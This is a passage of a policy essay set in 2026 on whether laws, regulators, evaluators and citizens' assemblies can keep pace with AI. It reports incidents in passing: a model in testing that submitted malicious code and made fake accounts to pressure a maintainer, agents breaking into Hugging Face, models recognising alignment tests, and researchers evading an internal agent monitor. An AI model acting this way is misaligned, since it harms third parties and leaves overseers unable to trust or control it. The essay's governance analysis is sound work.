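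By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and that its benchmark estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

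AI's help with research is probably one reason task length already doubles every 3.6 months, so it would be a mistake to multiply the two findings and expect it to double every 1.8 months.

### Five years of the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious AI law so far. More than five years passed between the proposal of the Act and the EU gaining the power to fine a frontier developer under it.

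| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agree on a text |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring, start to apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models start to apply |
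| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the rules for high-risk uses |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk uses, such as hiring, 16 months later than planned |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI built into regulated products, a year later than planned |

Negotiations took up 32 of the 63 months between the proposal of the EU's AI Act and the start of the Commission's power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Formal votes, legal checks and translation took another eight months, and companies and regulators then had two years to prepare. About half of the delay came after the negotiators had agreed on what the law would say. In the last 12 of the 63 months, makers of general-purpose models had legal duties, but the Commission could not fine them for breaching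 them.

The EU's slow negotiations had one large benefit. The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared while politicians were still negotiating, so they added a chapter on these models. If the EU had finished in the summer of 2022, the law would have lacked the part that matters most for frontier developers. The timing was lucky, but it is a fair example of how waiting can help when a technology is still developing.

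The best public model for most of 2023 was GPT-4, whose horizon METR estimates at less than four minutes. Today's models can do tasks several hundred times as long, yet the chapter still makes sense. It requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. None of these duties depends on models being limited to four-minute tasks. The figure most likely to go out of date is the training compute threshold above which the Act presumes that a model is dangerous enough for the strictest duties, and the Commission can change it without a new law.

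How quickly a law becomes outdated depends on what it regulates. A law that lists dangerous capabilities, or names the test a model must pass, could be out of date before it takes effect. A law that requires developers to show that their products are safe lasts much longer. Frances Kelsey, for example, blocked thalidomide under a law Congress passed in 1938, long before the drug existed.

The AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the market. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the testing of unreleased models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the Act may not apply when a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. This gap has little to do with the Act's age, because drafters could have closed it in 2021 or 2023 without predicting how long a task AI would be able to do.

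### California and Congress

California took just under two years to pass a law on frontier AI and bring it into force. Its legislature began work on a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A group of experts then advised him on what a better law would contain. State senator Scott Wiener introduced a milder bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it in September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

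SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send summaries to the state of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law therefore at least partly covers a company that lets an unreleased model do its research. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

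OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the breach of the country's Medicare portal, nearly twice the deadline for reports under California's SB 53. But SB 53 would probably not have required a report even if the portal had been in California, because the law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. This is a weakness in the drafting, since the speed of AI did not prevent legislators from writing a broader definition.

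Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. Senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in February, after a bill with almost the same name lapsed at the end of 2024 without a full Senate vote. Members have put at least as much effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban six weeks later by 99 votes to 1. In December, supporters tried and failed to attach a similar ban to a defence bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House still wants Congress to override those laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

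The 99–1 vote suggests that legislatures can move quickly. The Senate took six weeks to reject a measure that nearly all its members disliked. The United States has no federal frontier AI law mainly because too few people in power want one, or because they disagree about what it should contain.

Presidents can act faster than Congress, but their orders are easy to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His own order, signed on 2 June 2026, encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order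 also sets up secret government tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). Three months after the signing, the administration had not published the framework for its reviews.

### The accord of September

The fastest American response to the year's incidents was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, 17 days after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

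The text is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any risk that they help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. It should also make sure that they do not hack other systems.
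- **An internal team.** Its members check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This body independently checks whether the controls work.
- **A committee of the board.** Independent directors receive reports from all of the others and make sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's measures are all voluntary, though it allows that turning them into law may make sense later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

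Under deadlines the White House set on 3 December, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). If they meet these deadlines, the standards will come four months after the signing, roughly the time it takes task length to double. Legislatures rarely work that fast. The order is odd, though, because the companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due.

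The accord applies to training as well as release, so on paper it covers more of a laboratory's work than the AI Act can. But a company that ignores it faces no penalty, and an auditor who finds a serious fault can report it only to the board. The signatories agreed quickly partly because the accord required little of them.

### When public bodies were quick

Some governance institutions have responded within months. The UN General Assembly set up its scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. After the Hugging Face breach became public that July, the panel published a brief on the causes by the end of the year. It could not have done so if it had still needed to recruit its members in July. Because the brief is not binding, the experts did not have to negotiate its wording with the governments or companies it criticised.

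The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has gone further and tests some models before release. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the institute ran an alignment test on an earlier version. In 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment test, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the institute published in December. It is useful to learn this quickly, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere.

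The institute has moved quickly, but it has still made mistakes. In July it tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no real-world harm and published an investigation in October. A public tester working under the same time pressure as the companies can evidently make the same kind of error.

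The European Commission also acted quickly once it had enforcement powers. Since 2 August it has been able to examine general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

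If the Commission does so, it will have opened a formal case about five months after the discovery of the Hugging Face breach. The five years spent on the AI Act made this possible. Without the Act, the Commission would have had to ask the companies for voluntary answers or start drafting a law in July 2026.

### Money, staff and access

Drug regulators have far more money than the public bodies that test AI. Official budgets give a rough idea of the difference:

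| Body | Yearly budget |
|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to $10 million (2024, under its former name) |
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million |
| European Medicines Agency | about €480 million (2024) |
| US Food and Drug Administration, human drugs only | about $2.2 billion (2023) |

The FDA spends more than 200 times as much on regulating drugs as Congress gave the American AI testers, and about 25 times the British institute's budget. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the FDA oversees thousands of medicines and inspects factories around the world, while only a few companies build frontier models. Even so, the FDA charged $4.3 million in the 2025 financial year to review one new drug application with clinical data, so the fees from three applications would have covered the American AI testers' whole budget.

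Those fees are also good evidence that money can make a regulator faster. Congress introduced them in 1992, and the FDA used them to hire reviewers. The median time to approve a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002). The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from about 3.1 to 3.5 per cent. Apparently, much of the earlier delay was time spent waiting in a queue rather than extra scrutiny. The fees make the FDA depend on the industry it regulates, but AI testers also depend on the companies they test, because those companies decide what the testers may see.

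METR's work at Anthropic shows how much a small team with good access can do, and how a lack of legal powers limits it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for 11 weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models the public had not seen. They finished on 29 October and published a week later, when a slow regulator might still have been hiring staff.

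Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it did so to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean readers have to take the main conclusion partly on trust. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability research.

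METR also had an incentive to be polite, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it. Karpf predicted that embedded evaluators would face this kind of temptation.

The visit still produced a finding that Anthropic had not volunteered, that its models of mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reported this finding but agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

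A bigger budget would not have made the missing evidence public, because a non-profit can only ask for documents that a government can demand. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Public bodies are also short of expertise. METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

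### How much of the delay is necessary

Evaluation takes weeks or months. METR needs at least one or two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, partly because staff have to check whether the model cheated. Its visit to Anthropic took 78 days. The 30 days of early access in Trump's June order are therefore enough for standard tests, but not for an investigation as deep as the Anthropic visit. The 90 days in earlier drafts of the order would have been just enough.

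Making law takes longer, because people need time to read a proposal, object to it and vote. California signed SB 53 into law less than nine months after it was introduced, and could build on a year of argument over the previous bill. The EU took 32 months to find a text that a parliament and 27 governments could accept. Some of the extra time is unavoidable when more people are consulted, and a body representing the whole world would probably need even longer.

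The rest of the delay is easier to avoid. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards companies needed were late, which is a problem of capacity. Companies had also lobbied for relief. A regulator with trained staff could have started enforcing the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025. In Washington, a lack of political will explains more of the delay than deliberation or a lack of money does.

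Deliberation seems to account for at most about half of the EU's 63 months, and for only a small part of the absence of an American law. Even without every other cause of delay, legislatures would not keep pace with AI. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete grows nearly sixfold in nine months. A regulator that already has legal powers can decide within weeks or months, as the FDA did with Covid-19 vaccines. In that time, task length might grow by a fifth or double.

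### If the effects come slowly

The length of tasks AI can do in a test may be the wrong measure of how fast institutions need to act. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast AI's capabilities improve. A hospital that buys a better model still has to retrain its staff, change its procedures and work out who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that compares AI to electricity and the internet.

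On this view, a law that arrives two years after a new capability may still arrive before the capability affects most people. The delay to Europe's rules for hiring software might then be less damaging than it looks. Kapoor and colleagues still want serious reforms, and they want society's resilience to AI's harms, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central. METR's finding that models lag in judgement gives their view some support, because much of the work in a hospital or a ministry has no answer that a computer can check.

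Their argument is weaker for the decision that started the 2026 dispute. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within days, because its staff already know how to use it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had bought the capability or any organisation had adapted to it. Slow adoption gives a health ministry years to prepare for AI in hospitals, but it gives a regulator of frontier developers little extra time.

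## What surveys and citizens' assemblies show

A regulator with only weeks to decide has no time to consult the public, so it has to rely on existing polls. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

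In other polls this year, between 50 and 71 per cent of respondents said "too fast". The highest figure comes from a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in May, which Çelebi (2026) describes in *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*. The lowest comes from a September survey of 1,502 registered voters, which Gold (2026) reports in *The public wants a say in AI development*. That survey was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician and a top target of the AI industry, and the organisation would probably have welcomed a higher figure. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about, so members of Congress may lose few votes by ignoring the majority.

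### Support for a pause

According to a 2026 *Wall Street Journal* poll that Austin cites, 57 per cent of Americans favour immediate federal regulation, and 63 per cent favour a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to allow time for safeguards. The 63 per cent is hard to interpret because the pause covers both AI development and data-centre construction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49 per cent of Americans oppose new data centres in their area, and some of them may support a pause for that reason alone.

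Verasight, a polling company, asked 1,509 adults in the summer of 2025 about development only. The question described a temporary pause on AI systems that can do most tasks better than people, until regulation is stronger. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent were against and the rest were unsure. The wording probably raised support, since it mentioned that some experts had proposed the pause but not that others opposed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that about 60 per cent backed the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause in 2023. The questions differ too much to show a trend, but a majority evidently supported a pause well before the incidents of 2026.

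Support also depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, gave 1,007 likely voters a series of choices in June. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) includes these three:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
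| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

The ban would have covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it was close to a pause. Three times as many voters chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation as when the alternative was mandatory standards. Many people who tell pollsters they want a pause may therefore mean they want rules. If the *Wall Street Journal* had offered binding standards as an alternative, its 63 per cent might have been much smaller. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

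The institute's figures also have weaknesses. It recruited voters from panels that people choose to join. Its "no regulation" option made users responsible for all illegal activity, which few people would find attractive, and this helps explain why even a ban beat it.

People may also support a pause that they don't expect or even want. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) heard from 37 early signatories of the Future of Life Institute's letter and found that almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. One, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line". The signatories wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public. They were experts, but people answering a poll can also choose "pause" to mean "do something".

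Outside the United States, pollsters have asked less about the pace of AI. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent of British adults favoured banning AI that is smarter than humans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, against 39 per cent of Americans. Ipsos's online sample in China over-represents educated city-dwellers, and people can like AI products while also wanting frontier research to slow down. It is therefore unsafe to assume either that the Chinese public shares American unease or that it would oppose a joint slowdown.

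### The price that pollsters leave out

Several pollsters do mention a drawback of caution, but usually only that AI would develop more slowly. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". In a 2025 Gallup poll, Americans preferred to keep safety and security rules even if development slowed (80 per cent, according to the Longterm Wiki). In the Axios Harris poll of the same year, 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23 per cent preferred rapid progress, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025).

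For many people, slowing AI down is hardly a drawback. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast will probably see the delay a rule would cause as another reason to support it.

Losing ground to China is a more concrete drawback of delay. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that in December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favoured careful development, while two in ten favoured rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covers the AP-NORC poll, which asked how important different goals should be to the government without making people choose between them. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

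An older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, comes closest to a proper test of the argument about China because respondents answered the same question twice. At first, 19 per cent wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent did, but 50 per cent still preferred limits.

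None of these questions mentions that waiting could delay cures. This is a serious omission, because delayed cures are the main harm cited in the case against waiting, and cures are the benefit Americans most want from AI. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, and 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three hopes. A fairer question would include both sides, such as "Would you accept new cancer treatments two years later if the delay cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 per cent to 15?" Nobody knows how people would answer. If mentioning cures cut support for Verasight's pause by 14 points, 53 per cent would still support it, but mentioning China as well might remove that majority.

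People also disagree about what a slowdown would delay. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its staff and American adults the same questions. *The AI expectations gap*, published in October, reports that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Someone who doubts that a great discovery is close will think a two-year slowdown loses little, but may also see less danger to avoid. If the public came to share the staff's forecast, support for a slowdown could rise or fall.

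### A regulator that few people trust

Americans want the government to have more power over AI, although they doubt it will use that power well. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a July poll of 1,690 adults in which 80 per cent supported federal authority to block a risky system and 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release. Only 9 per cent thought industry-drafted rules were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 per cent thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

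Yet 63 per cent of voters lack confidence that the federal government can regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than chose either party. Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters also said the Trump administration and Congress take AI's risks too lightly.

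These answers are consistent, because people can think Congress is a poor regulator and still not want AI developers to take over its role. Developers therefore can't claim that the public would rather leave the decision to them, and Congress can't assume that people will trust its decision because voters elected it.

### Panels chosen by lottery

A poll records what people think of a subject to which they may have given very little thought. A citizens' assembly gives a small group time to study it first:

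1. The organisers invite people at random and choose from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, education and region.
2. Experts and campaigners with opposing views brief the members and answer questions.
3. Members discuss the subject in small groups with trained moderators.
4. They vote on recommendations and present them to the body that convened them.

The few panels on AI have been small. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data took 11 members of the British public to events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit. After four days, they called for a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members. In early 2024 the Belgian government gathered 60 people, chosen by lottery, for three weekends to discuss AI in the European Union. Negotiators had already agreed on the text of the AI Act, so the panel was too late to change it.

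Canadian assemblies on the related subject of democratic expression online recommended a digital regulator, an ombudsperson and more transparency about algorithms, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. None of these panels was asked to decide how fast frontier developers should go.

Deliberation can change people's minds a good deal. In America in One Room, a 2019 experiment, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and health care, while a control group stayed at home. The Democrats and Republicans who took part moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. It is harder to guess which way opinion on AI would move. Members of an assembly might become more cautious after hearing how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and less so after meeting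 patients waiting for a treatment.

Governments do not always act on what citizens' assemblies recommend. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country legalise abortion, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised 150 citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". He immediately rejected three of the 149, and his government later weakened many others. When the members met again in 2021, they gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had used their work. The Irish assembly had more influence largely because politicians put the question to voters.

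### A global assembly as witness

Landemore and Tang believe that rivals who would all gain from a shared slowdown need assurance that the others are keeping to it. They welcome embedded evaluators but consider them insufficient. Evaluators can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, if the company being evaluated engages them and defines the level of risk they judge it against. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the developers and national governments. They hope the American and Chinese governments would believe such an assembly even if they don't believe each other.

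Setting up a global citizens' assembly could take years. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made an early case for choosing citizens at random, in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*. In early 2024, Landemore wrote of plans to launch a permanent global assembly at a UN summit that September. According to Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, organisers were still setting one up in March 2025, and its first subject was to be climate. Once an assembly exists and has money, translators and members, the deliberation itself need not take long. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for government by lottery, points out that a panel can reconvene quickly.

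Governments might also refuse to obey a global citizens' assembly. If its 100 seats matched the world's population, the United States would have about four, and China and India about 17 or 18 each. It is hard to imagine an American president halting a training run because the assembly asked. Chinese members might also be afraid to vote against their government's position, which would make Americans trust the result less. And with only 100 members, chance alone could shift a vote by about 10 points, so a 55 to 45 result would be weak evidence of what the rest of humanity would decide after the same briefings.

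Without legal powers, the assembly would have to rely on embarrassing governments. An earlier global assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, presented a declaration to the UN climate conference in Glasgow in 2021, but no government had to act on it. A public verdict might still have some effect on a government that had already promised to slow down and wanted others to believe its promise.

Members of a citizens' assembly could not judge most technical risks. They could not detect a secret training run or tell whether a model was deceiving its testers, so they would have to rely on the same evaluators whose findings the assembly was supposed to make credible. Whoever chose the experts could also influence the result, since experts disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. But members would not need technical training to say how large a risk they would accept for an earlier cure.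 The assembly could set the acceptable level of risk, and inspectors could report whether a developer had exceeded it. Evaluators would then no longer have to use a limit written by the company they were checking.

This division of work would also make the assembly's slowness less of a problem. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies set limits in advance for officials who may have to respond quickly, then review whether they acted legitimately. These limits could go out of date. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement* imagines a world climate assembly in the early 1970s that treated climate change as a problem for the distant future, and warns that people might have kept citing its conclusion for decades. An AI assembly would therefore need to meet again whenever the technology changed substantially, perhaps every few months at the current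 pace.

Others want to consult far more people. Assemblies usually have tens or hundreds of members, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, describes AI tools that could extend deliberation to many more. It reports that the British government used such tools to sort the views of more than 100,000 people before its 2023 summit. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* proposes that AI companies use their best models to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and who should govern it. That would be quick, but the companies would be running a consultation about their own power. The respondents would also be people who use AI, and they would not hear the briefings and arguments that distinguish an assembly from a poll.

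If the organisers solved all these problems and every member of a global assembly voted for developers to work at half speed, developers would know what well-informed people want, and fewer people could complain that nobody had asked them. But half speed could still be too fast to keep a dangerous model under control, or slow enough to let a less careful rival take the lead. Economists and philosophers have had to guess how much risk of death people would accept for a longer or richer life, and a few hundred assembly members with a month to think about it could give them a number.

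## Proposals for institutions that can act in time

A citizens' assembly could say how much risk people will accept, but somebody else would have to apply that limit to a particular model within weeks. Most recent proposals try to do the slow work in advance, so that officials have less to decide in an emergency.

### Evaluators inside the company

Before developers began to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Some risks also lie outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the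 breach supports the argument.

Six employees of METR now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of the company's own risk assessors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides which information qualifies.

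Greater access has not always meant that the public learns more. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the company's internal report and worked under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. Anthropic removed nothing from their review, but it cut most of the key evidence from METR's much deeper November assessment. METR could at least disclose the cuts, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

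A trial at OpenAI had a more visible result. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to evade the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways around it, and also found that OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained with rewards for completing tasks. In October OpenAI said it now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The researchers had no power to order the change, so the trial shows that access alone can help when a company is willing to act on what outsiders find.

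The bank supervisors whom Amodei cites as a precedent can read confidential records and demand changes. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that such supervision began as an agreement among banks and only later became legally binding, which is some reason to tolerate a voluntary start. But supervisors with legal powers do not always use them. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them.

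In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that the comparison with banks is misleading because METR has too few staff and too many ties to Anthropic, which can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges points out that METR has about 35 employees and works from a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which is worth money. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a foundation whose main backers invest in Anthropic.

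These ties would probably disqualify a financial auditor. But METR still contradicted Anthropic in November over whether the company's models had crossed a warning threshold, so Gyges's conclusion that METR cannot be a meaningful check goes too far. However, one honest report is weak evidence about what would happen in a worse dispute, with a major release at stake. Every outsider with employee-like access also gives thieves another possible way in. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, although it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

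More money for evaluation is coming, but from the industry. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Their combined investment would be at least $400 million a year, 40 times the budget Congress gave the government's AI testers. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence among the requirements for an evaluator. Accenture, which makes money by helping businesses use AI and is investing alongside the company it examines, does not obviously meet that requirement.

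Landemore and Tang object that evaluators engaged by one company cannot reassure another, and their objection would hold even if every evaluator were honest. Rivals would want to see the evidence that Anthropic had slowed down, but Anthropic withheld METR's evidence from them in November. Different evaluators may also use different methods. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare.

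The same evaluators could visit every developer and report only whether each has kept to an agreed limit, such as a cap on the computing power it uses for research. OpenAI would then learn whether Anthropic had obeyed the cap without learning what it had discovered. A government or another outside body would have to choose the evaluators, because companies would otherwise pick lenient ones. Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent this, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

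### Amodei's five principles

Evaluators can report that a company is going too fast, but they cannot slow it down. In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a law that could:

1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks of each new frontier model when it starts to train it or use it internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, an internal use or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk.
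3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** For 60 to 90 days at first, a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. An agency can lengthen the wait.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** An agency blocks models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

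Parekh reads the second and fifth principles together as close to a licence to train, because an agency could stop a developer from building a model at all, even without an immediate danger. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay for OpenAI proposing shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become. Developers would raise these limits only as they proved their safeguards. Altman and Brockman proposed no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

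Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on research computing because thresholds reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap because an inspector can count chips and check what they are doing, whereas an agency that applies a threshold has to judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is hard to judge because there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and a model with good test results may have learned to game the tests. She would rather have companies publish their evidence than have outsiders certify conclusions nobody else can examine.

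Lifland's cap seems the better starting point, since an agency could enforce it before the science of AI safety matures. Its weakness is that it would hold careful and reckless companies to the same limit. Lifland also supports giving the government power to block dangerous models. He expects its judgements to be disputed, but thinks that is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own benefit.

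### How waiting periods add up

Since the 1970s, American law has required companies planning a large merger to notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. Officials who want a closer look can demand more documents, which extends the wait. If they do nothing, the companies may go ahead. The rule gives regulators time to act, but also a reason not to delay indefinitely.

A wait before using a new AI model slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers keep using the previous model. Suppose a developer already uses model 1 for research, and each later model would take 120 days to build at the speed model 1 allows. Research is 1.5 times as fast with model 2 as with model 1, twice as fast with model 3, 2.5 times as fast with model 4 and three times as fast with model 5.

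| Model | Day finished without a wait | Day finished with 60-day waits | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 0 days |
| 3 | 200 | 220 | 20 days |
| 4 | 260 | 295 | 35 days |
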